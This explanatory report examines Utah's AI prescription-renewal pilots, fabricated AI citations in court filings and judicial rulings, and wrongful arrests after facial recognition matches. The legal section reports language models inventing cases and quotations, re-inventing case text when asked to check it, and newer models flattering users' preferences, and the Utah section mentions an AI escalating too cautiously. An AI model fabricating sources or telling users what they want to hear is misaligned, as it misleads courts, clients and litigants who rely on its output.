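Utah did set pass marks for Nolla. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), to advance, the AI must agree with the reviewing doctor at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient should not get the drug or needs a doctor immediately. If Utah applied the 95% mark to Doctronic, the company would fail on its 91% agreement rate and pass on its 97% rate, so a pass mark has to specify whose agreement counts.

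The 95% requirement is a reasonably good test of agreement. An AI that agrees with doctors 90% of the time in the long run has only about a 6% chance of agreeing in at least 95 of 100 cases, while one that agrees 98% of the time would almost certainly pass. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla found agreement above 96% in its internal tests.

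Passing the hard-stop requirement may be much weaker evidence, even though the requirement sounds stricter. If only five of the first 100 patients have a hard stop, the AI can pass by catching those five. An AI that misses 45% of hard stops would still catch all five about one time in twenty. Nolla could test this much better by running several hundred invented patients with known hard stops through the system. This would endanger nobody and take days rather than months.

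### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the Doctronic agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April 2026, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board argued that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

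The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. It invited the board to help examine the data and future proposals.

This was a good reason not to suspend phase one, in which the AI was not yet prescribing alone, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases. The state said only that the AI would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to them. The American College of Physicians wants the board to oppose that move until there is independently validated evidence. The state could meet this demand without stopping the pilot by staying in phase one longer and having doctors from outside the company review the cases.

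The state changed the pilot after the dispute. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) examined another of the critics' complaints, that Doctronic doesn't have the patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but it can't reliably show that their kidneys have since worsened, that they are pregnant or that a hospital told them to stop taking it. The office concedes that such information matters most in long-term care, which is what Doctronic's AI handles.

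The Office nonetheless decided against requiring the full record. It pointed out that doctors often approve refills in batches with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without a doctor's approval. The requirement would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, a group that includes 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it record the reasons when patients decline.

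This argument is fair for most drugs on the list, but part of it is inconsistent. In the memorandum, the state says the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and current laboratory results before the AI can renew blood thinners. It also proposes removing flecainide and asking about signs of bleeding before every blood-thinner renewal. These rules would in effect require the missing information for the drugs where it matters most, which seems better than requiring it for everyone or for nobody. But the state did not propose them until four months after launch. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs from the list.

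Utah involved the board earlier the next time. Nolla met with board members before the state approved the acne pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

### Who is liable for a harmful renewal

Ordinarily, a patient harmed by a careless prescription can sue the prescriber, and the licensing board can discipline the prescriber. Utah's agreement with Doctronic weakens the threat of discipline, because the state promises not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the clinician didn't deal directly with the patient. In phase three, the named prescriber may therefore never have seen the prescription.

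Under the agreement, patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover claims against the state offices involved. But keeping that right doesn't settle whether a court would hold software to a doctor's standard of care, or who would have breached it. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, examined the pilot in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026). According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when prescribing errors injure patients.

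The company's terms of service made this worse. According to the May memorandum, they said Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient renewing three drugs every month at $4 each would pay $72 in six months, so the limit would be $200, far less than the cost of a night in hospital.

The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. That should help patients. But insurance normally pays only when the company is liable, so it can't replace clear terms. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point, which would give an injured patient better evidence than many paper records.

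Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), similarly preserves remedies for people physically harmed by the AI, except where the agreement grants relief.

### Pressure to widen the pilots

Mello also warned of *scope creep*, in which a company changes or expands a system after approval without the scrutiny the system first received. Doctronic's co-founders have already discussed two such changes. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company would like to add drugs, possibly including some injectables, once the system has proved safe. Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the AI to approve more renewals, because doctors had found many of its escalations overcautious.

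If tuning removed only the overcautious escalations, the AI's approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%, and more patients would get their medicine without waiting for a doctor. But no adjustment is likely to be that precise, and the AI would probably also approve some requests that needed a doctor. The results from the first 250 patients would then come from a more cautious AI than the one in use. Utah could restart the count after a significant change, or at least require prior review for new drugs and for the kinds of request the AI used to escalate. The state said in its data sheet that it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution.

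Utah also expanded the programme in October 2026, approving two other health pilots alongside Nolla's. August AI's system will renew long-term medication, and Expect Fitness's will plan pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, notes that the three pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Nolla hopes to build an AI that makes a much wider range of medical decisions. Success with acne creams would be weak evidence that such an AI would work, because the patients and the possible harms would be different.

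### The case for access

The board's concern that patients may go too long without a proper assessment has to be weighed against the risk that they run out of medicine. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can handle an eligible request in minutes once it no longer needs a doctor's prior approval.

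The possible benefit is large. The May memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which includes being unable to afford the drug. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so these figures imply roughly 375 deaths a year in the state. Easier renewals could probably prevent far fewer, since people who miss their medicine often have other problems that raise their risk of dying, and an AI can't make an expensive drug cheaper.

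The stakes are lower for acne, but the shortage of care is clearer. Nolla says that the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have none. Its app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300.

Utah doesn't yet know whether either service improves anyone's health. On its status page for Doctronic, the state says there is no robust evidence of benefit so far, because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, after safety. Starting with safety makes sense, but Utah may therefore have to decide whether to let the AI prescribe alone before it knows whether patients benefit. It could start measuring one benefit now by using pharmacy records to check whether Doctronic's patients go without their medicine for fewer days than similar patients who renew through a clinic.

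## Invented citations in court filings and rulings

In Utah's prescribing trials, a contract sets out who checks the AI's output and when. Courts have long had a simpler rule, that whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents. But since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed thousands of false citations that they took from AI systems without checking. The AI has no delegated authority, because a person decides what to file. The harm comes from unchecked output, and it grows when a judge includes that output in a ruling.

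Citations matter because courts in countries such as the US and England generally follow earlier decisions on the same point. A lawyer supports an argument by citing cases that reached the same conclusion, and the judge relies on the lawyer to describe them honestly.

### Why a model produces a case that does not exist

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and legal citations are unusually easy to predict because they have a fixed form, with two names, a court, a year and a number. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these errors, told the news agency AFP that an AI can easily follow this template and generate fakes, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A lawyer suing an airline got two invented cases from ChatGPT, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*.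 Both look like real lawsuits, and no lawyer knows enough cases by heart to be sure they are fake.

A real case cited for something it did not decide is harder to catch than an invented one. The name, court and number are all correct, so looking up the case is not enough and someone has to read the decision. One US ruling discussed below cited *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* as having applied a certain doctrine in favour of investors. The case is real, but the court had rejected the investors' arguments under that doctrine and dismissed their suit.

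Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors by LawDistrict, a legal services company. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresented cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, since they take longer to find and courts tend to concentrate on the clearest fakes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a New York magistrate judge who fined a lawyer $2,500 for fabricated citations. The judge did not count real cases whose holdings were completely mischaracterised, but said they might deserve sanctions too.

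### Asking the same chatbot

The first well-known instance was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim in New York. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief with at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the court ordered the passenger's side to produce them. One of the passenger's lawyers asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases it had cited, instead of looking for the decisions, and gave the court the results. Judge Castel called the legal analysis in one of them "gibberish" and in June 2023 fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

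A chatbot that has invented a case can just as easily invent the case's text. Asking it again therefore provides no independent check, but lawyers still do it. In a Louisiana case from 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotes that were false or misrepresented. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations personally, and 14 of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist.

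### How many cases there are

*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. In June the cases came from 35 countries. According to the software company Vaquill, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October, or about two-thirds, were from the US. LawDistrict found that people representing themselves were responsible for 60% of the US cases, with lawyers and others responsible for the rest.

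The total is certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many false citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. There is no official count, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it did not systematically track such incidents. Counts also depend on which cases are included. Charlotin had 59 British cases in June, while Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 in October by including suspected ones.

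The count also can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain a false citation, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Charlotin thinks the cases are relatively few.

The number of cases may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, and largely credits better AI tools. Part of the fall probably reflects a delay in finding cases. Subtracting those four figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin must have found most of the other 254 later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. Meanwhile, AI use has risen; Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real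 Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Even if the number of cases has only stayed flat while use rose, the error rate per filing has probably dropped.

### What the English High Court requires

The High Court of England and Wales dealt with two such cases together in its June 2025 judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025).

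In the first case, a homeless man was suing a London council for temporary housing. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates, so a search for the number alone would have found the real one. The barrister also wrote that a law required the council to provide housing, but the law used the word "may". When the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, the man's legal team replied that any citation errors were "cosmetic".

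The barrister, who was still in training when she wrote the document, denied using AI. In the court's view, she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and either would have been contempt of court. The court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because questions about her supervision remained unanswered, but referred her to her regulator.

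In the second case, a businessman claiming £89.4 million did his own research with AI, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the application.

The judgment requires lawyers to check AI research against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' free collection of judgments, before they use it to advise a client or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research, so the solicitor could not blame his client. The court rejected another tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the danger by telling the AI not to answer when unsure, and regarded checking the output as the critical safeguard.

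Supervisors have duties as well. The head of the law centre that had hired the barrister received a clear letter saying that the five cases did not exist. He approved her evasive reply, asking only that "me" and "I" be changed to "we". The court referred him to the solicitors' regulator, though it accepted that he had not known the cases were fake and that his charity was overstretched. It also told managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that their lawyers comply, and judges at future hearings of this kind can ask whether they have done so.

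That is the most useful part of the judgment, because the profession already had plenty of written guidance and the court concluded that it was not enough on its own. A warning depends on each lawyer remembering it, whereas a managing partner can require a second person to look up every citation. The law centre now checks all citations from the barristers it hires.

The problem continued after the judgment. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the report, which is quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

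### When the error enters a ruling

The opposing side is usually a good check on a filing because it has a strong reason to look for mistakes and normally gets to respond before the judge decides. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* and the council's solicitor in *Ayinde* found the fake citations this way.

This check fails if the opponent can't afford a lawyer or makes the same mistake. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) describes a Mississippi dispute over legal fees in which lawyers on both sides filed invented citations. On each side, one lawyer had used AI without verifying the output and another had signed the filing without reading it.

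A ruling takes effect before the losing side can check its citations. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI:

| | Judge Neals, New Jersey | Judge Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| What the ruling did | Let investors continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix | Temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools |
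| Who used AI | A law school intern, with ChatGPT | A law clerk, with Perplexity |
| Errors | Three cases with the outcome reversed, and invented quotes | Wrong parties, misquoted state law, and four people with no part in the case |
| Issued | 30 June | 20 July |
| Withdrawn or replaced | 23 July | 23 July |

Lawyers for the losing side caught the errors in both rulings, but only after the rulings came out. In the three weeks before Neals withdrew his opinion, investors suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited it in their own case. Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (2025) reports that they stopped relying on it after the company's lawyers objected.

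A false citation also becomes harder to catch once a ruling repeats it. Anyone who looks up an invented case cited in a brief will find nothing. But if a judge repeats the citation, the next lawyer can cite the judge's ruling, which does exist. To find the mistake, someone would then have to check the cases cited in a ruling that most lawyers would trust.

Both judges explained what happened in letters to the courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern had broken a rule against AI research, which the judge had previously given staff only verbally. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Each chambers normally reviewed drafts several times and used citation-checking software, but in both cases someone had published an early draft that had not been through this review.

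Neals has since put the ban in writing and strengthened his review procedure. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and attaches a printed copy of each cited case to the final draft. Wingate's change is probably the stronger safeguard, because anyone can see when the copies are missing, while staff can still break a written ban without anyone noticing. But neither letter describes anything that would make it impossible for staff to publish the wrong file.

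State courts have an additional weak point because many state judges rely on lawyers to draft their orders (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, an order contained two fictitious cases that the husband's lawyer had cited earlier (Watkins, 2025). The lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. She then defended it on appeal with a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeal court cancelled the order and imposed a $2,500 penalty, the most it could.

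Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft both the brief opposing her request and an order refusing it, and in September 2025 the trial court issued an order largely based on that draft. Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, found numerous fictitious or misattributed citations in the order. Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled it nearly eight months after it was issued, barred the prosecutor from appearing before the court for six months, and prohibited lawyers for either side from drafting the replacement. Payne has had to wait longer for a proper answer, though none of this shows that she deserved a new trial. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) describes another such order, which the state's Court of Appeals dealt with a month after the Supreme Court's ruling.

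### Why sanctions have not stopped it

Sanctions vary widely, even for similar conduct:

| Case | False citations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, 2023 | At least six invented cases, which the lawyers then defended | $5,000 fine |
| *Ayinde*, 2025 | Five invented cases | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre, and referral to regulators |
| Louisiana, 2026 | Seven false or misrepresented quotes | $1,000 fine and a three-hour course |
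| Mississippi, 2026 | Invented citations from both sides | Fines of $1,000 to $3,500 and two-year bans from the district |
| *Flycatcher*, 2026 | 14 invented cases, and more after a warning | The client lost by default, and the lawyer owed $38,878 in fees and costs |

Suppose it takes a minute to look up a citation and ten minutes to read the relevant part of the case. At $300 an hour, looking up all 60 citations in a brief would cost $300, and reading the relevant parts of the cases would cost $3,000. If a lawyer who skips the work has a 10% chance of a $5,000 fine, the expected fine is $500. That justifies looking up the cases but not reading them. Fines of this size therefore do little to deter lawyers from misrepresenting real cases, although the damage to their reputations may deter them.

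Even so, some lawyers skip the one-hour check that is clearly worth doing. They probably don't weigh the risk at all, because they believe the output. The Louisiana lawyer thought Claude's corrections were accurate, and the businessman in the English case was completely confident in his research. Experiments covered later examine why people accept wrong output so readily. Other lawyers sign for a colleague they trust, or don't realise that the summary above their search results came from an AI. The problem isn't confined to small practices. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge for about three dozen errors, some of them invented by AI, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

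Sanctions on lawyers also do not affect most of the people responsible, at least in the US, because they represent themselves. Someone who brings a single lawsuit has no law licence to lose and has probably never heard of *Mata*. Sharp recounts the case of a British taxpayer who cited nine invented decisions and did not know that free websites publish real ones.

### Error rates and remedies

The best-known error rates are out of date. *Shahid* quotes a 2024 article on research in which GPT-3.5 and other models of its time gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's main ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% for specialised legal tools, which search a database of real cases and give the model what they find. There seem to be no comparable public figures for the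 tools lawyers use now.

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a Nature report on an analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest general models almost never cited academic sources that did not exist, a large improvement over older ones. That finding doesn't cover court decisions, or whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for. The analysis also found that newer models approve of users' preferences more often. Lawyers usually ask for cases that help their client, so a model with this tendency might overstate how well a real case supports the client's position.

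A remedy for invented cases may therefore do little about misrepresented ones. Disclosure rules, which make people state that they used AI, are the weakest option. They help a judge choose which filings to check, but that help will fade once nearly every lawyer uses AI and nearly every filing carries the same label. People also can't disclose AI use that they don't know about.

Florida now requires filers to certify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". Certification could help people without lawyers, who may not know that they have to check citations. It adds less for lawyers, who already vouch, by signing a federal filing, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their position. The New York lawyer fined $2,500 had said she usually checked every citation by hand, but the judge found that she obviously had not done so in that case.

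Automatic checking is more promising. Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. Software can look up a case and search its text for a quotation, so it could in principle catch both invented cases and false quotations, which made up 73% of the errors in LawDistrict's analysis. It must also check that the case's name matches its number, or *El Gendi* would pass. It will wrongly flag some real cases that are missing from its database. If one citation in 1,000 is invented and the software flags 1% of the real ones, only about 9% of the citations it flags will be invented. A court should therefore respond to a flagged citation by asking for a copy of the case, not by imposing a fine.

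Somebody still has to read the real cases, and fines and regulators are the main way to make lawyers do it. Courts could catch invented cases by running the software on every filing as it arrives, which would also help people who can't afford a lawyer to correct mistakes before a judge sees them. Courts could also run it on their own rulings in the system that publishes them, so that an unchecked draft like those of Neals and Wingate could not be published.

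## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

US police have jailed innocent people after facial recognition matches that nobody checked against other evidence. The software has no delegated authority, since an officer requests the arrest warrant and a judge signs it. Its matches are harder to check than a chatbot's legal citations, which a lawyer can look up in court records. Police have no such record to consult, and looking at the two faces only repeats the software's comparison.

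### How a search finds a suspect

Police start with a *probe*, an image of the unknown person, often a still from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers and compares it with every photo in the *gallery*, a database that may hold mugshots or driving licence photos. It scores each photo for similarity and returns the highest-scoring ones as a ranked list of candidates.

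The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, tests facial recognition programs. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes two ways to run a search. One returns only photos that score above a threshold, and may return none. The other, which police have traditionally used, returns a fixed number of candidates however low they score. If that number is eight and the culprit isn't in the gallery, police get eight innocent people, ranked by how much they look like the culprit. Police can't tell from the scores that this has happened, because the scores are not probabilities.

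If the culprit is in the gallery in 60% of searches, even software that never missed anyone would rank the wrong person first in the other 40%. So the positive predictive value depends on who is in the gallery as well as on the software.

### What the published error rates measure

The best facial recognition programs are extremely accurate with good photos. In NIST's March 2025 results, the leading program had an error rate of 0.07% when searching 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. Even the program that ranked eleventh at matching webcam images to 1.6 million mugshots put the right person first in 99.93% of searches. The leaders keep changing, and in August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place on the 12-million-mugshot test.

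These figures describe searches for people who are in the gallery. NIST separately measures how often a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a false match, and that rate depends on the threshold. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) compares mugshot programs at a threshold where 0.3% of such searches return a false match. Police who ask for a fixed number of candidates use no threshold, so every search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns false candidates.

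Surveillance images are also much worse than mugshots. The camera may be high up or far away, the picture blurred or compressed, and the person looking elsewhere. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) tested 31 programs on video. The table gives the share of people the best program missed in each scene.

| Scene | People in gallery | Missed in 2015 | Missed in 2024 |
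|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The improvement is large, but these galleries are tiny compared with a state's driving licence photos. The scenes also allowed different numbers of false matches, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The 20% for video journalism is probably the best warning for police work, because people in those clips often face away from the camera and the gallery photos are uncontrolled too. When a poor image pushes the right photo down the list, photos of other people rank above it.

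### Why a larger database produces more false candidates

Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. If the culprit is not in a database of N people, a search will produce N ÷ 1,000,000 false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ.

| People in gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
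| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | Over 99.9% |

An operator can raise the threshold to compensate, but the software will then miss more real matches. The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, and NIST notes that some programs keep their false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows.

A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit. It can't add names to a fixed list of eight candidates, but it makes the false ones look more like the culprit. The closest stranger among 12 million people will usually resemble the culprit far more than the closest among 10,000, so when the culprit isn't in the database, the wrong candidate is more convincing.

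False matches are also generally more common for women and for people of African or Asian descent. In one program that NIST tested on good photos, photos of two different Nigerian women over 65 falsely matched about once in 72 comparisons, while photos of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 did so about once in 16,000. Many other programs have smaller gaps.

### Robert Williams and the photo line-up

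In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A facial recognition search of the security video wrongly flagged the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man, as a likely match, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Police then showed a photo line-up that included Williams to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person, and she picked him. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

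The American Civil Liberties Union, which sued on Williams's behalf, alleges in its account of the case, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that the detective misled the judge by leaving facts out of the warrant request. Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when police ran the search.

A witness's identification adds little to a facial recognition match, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose a witness shown a line-up containing the real culprit picks him 70% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man because his phone was near the shop, he looks no more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and the witness might pick him 10% of the time. If the software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. Suppose also that before the line-up there is an even chance that the suspect is guilty. Being picked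 raises the probability of guilt to 88% for a suspect found through his phone, but only to 58% for one chosen by the software.

The check in Williams's case was even weaker, because the contractor had seen the thief only in the video used for the search. She could only offer a second opinion on the resemblance.

Extra reviewers have the same limitation if they look at the same two photos. After Williams's arrest, Detroit police adopted a policy that required three sign-offs and treated a match only as a tip, according to their statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In February 2023 they still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she did not commit. Three reviewers may well catch a careless match, but a good lookalike can fool all three. The EU's two-person rule for biometric identification, covered later, can fail in the same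 way. Phone records, fingerprints or bank statements are better checks because they can contradict a match even if the suspect looks very like the culprit.

### Angela Lipps's 163 days

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army ID to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*. The legal website FindLaw reports that Fargo police got a facial recognition match through the state's intelligence centre. The match identified Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

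Accounts differ on which image the search used. FindLaw and FOX 29 describe surveillance footage, while IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* says it was the photo on the fake card. The IBTimes UK article also says the search ran on Clearview AI, whose gallery holds billions of photos collected from the web. Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* adds that a detective compared the match with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos, a check that also relied on resemblance.

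US Marshals arrested her on 14 July. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Nobody there interviewed her properly until 19 December, about 50 days later. The charges were dismissed on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest.

Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that the woman's bank records put her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes. Those records existed before the police requested a warrant, and the distance should have prompted the detective to look for them. A search of a national photo database can return a lookalike from anywhere, so if a suspect lives 1,200 miles from the crime, police need some evidence that she travelled.

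According to A&E, Lipps says a detective saw the mistake after five minutes of conversation with her. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog, FindLaw reports. Fargo's interim police chief told A&E that the initial investigation "could have been more complete", and the department has since adopted a formal facial recognition policy. The department refused to apologise, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026).

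### How many people police have wrongly arrested

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists known US cases up to an arrest in Orlando, Florida, in August 2025. Tom's Hardware called Lipps "at least the ninth" American affected.

The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher. Some cases become public only when someone sues or a journalist investigates, often long after the arrest. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* concerns Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024. It also mentions a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail after a false match, a case reporters had revealed only the week before the article appeared. Other defendants may never learn that police used the software. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, told Newsday that people charged after a match and a line-up often face significant pressure.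 An innocent person who pleads guilty to get out of jail won't appear on any list of wrongful arrests.

These cases can't show how often a match leads police to the wrong person, because there is no national count of searches or of correct matches.

### The Detroit settlement

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paying him $300,000 without admitting liability. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the full agreement and the new police rules.

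| Subject | What the police must do |
|---|---|
| Arrests | Have independent, reliable evidence. A match is not enough, even if a witness also picks the suspect from a line-up. |
| Line-ups | Have a supervisor confirm independent evidence against the suspect first. Show the line-up only to people who saw the culprit in person, and have an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect run it. |
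| Training | Teach detectives in units that use the software how it works, what makes it unreliable, and that studies have found it less accurate for darker skin. |
| Past cases | Audit every arrest and warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell the prosecutor about any without independent evidence. |
| Searches | Use only still images, and only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion. |
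| Disclosure | Attach a report to any warrant request describing the image's quality, any editing, and how many other photos of the suspect are in the gallery. |

The rule on line-ups may matter more than the one on arrests. A witness who picks a lookalike may later remember that face instead of the culprit's, and police can't repeat the test with a fresh memory. The limit on searches would have protected both Williams and Lipps, because it rules out searches in shoplifting and bank fraud cases. The count of a suspect's other photos is useful too, because if the gallery holds five photos and the software matched only the oldest, police have reason to doubt the match.

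The rules don't define how strong the independent evidence must be. A supervisor in a hurry might accept a witness's description of a tall man in a red cap, even though it fits thousands of people.

The agreement has better enforcement than a normal police policy because the court can enforce it until June 2028, the city can't weaken the rules before then, and an officer who breaks the facial recognition rules can be dismissed. The police must also give a civilian board weekly figures on searches, leads and confirmed violations. But these figures don't include the evidence behind each arrest, and the police department carries out its own audit, which was due around the end of 2024. Board member Ricardo Moore said in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement* that the police were less open than they claimed and that the settlement was only a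 start.

The ACLU of Georgia's list has no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rules work. Detroit had three known cases in about four years, and at that rate the chance of no new cases between the settlement and August 2025, when the last arrest on the list occurred, was roughly 40%. There may also be cases that have not surfaced yet.

### Whether police should use it at all

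Police argue that a match can give them a lead when they have nothing else. New York's police department reported that in 2019 its facial recognition unit received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murder cases and 66 rape cases. The department did not say how many of these leads pointed to the right person. Even if only half did, the software would have helped identify more than a thousand suspects in one year. Some of them would probably have hurt someone else if police had not found them.

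Opponents reply that police have had rules and have broken them. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the Detroit policies the best in the nation but any police use of the software deeply problematic. Supporters called Williams's arrest an isolated mistake, and more arrests followed. Williams would prefer that police not use the software at all. A ban would also be much easier to monitor than a requirement for independent evidence, which outsiders can check only by reading each case file.

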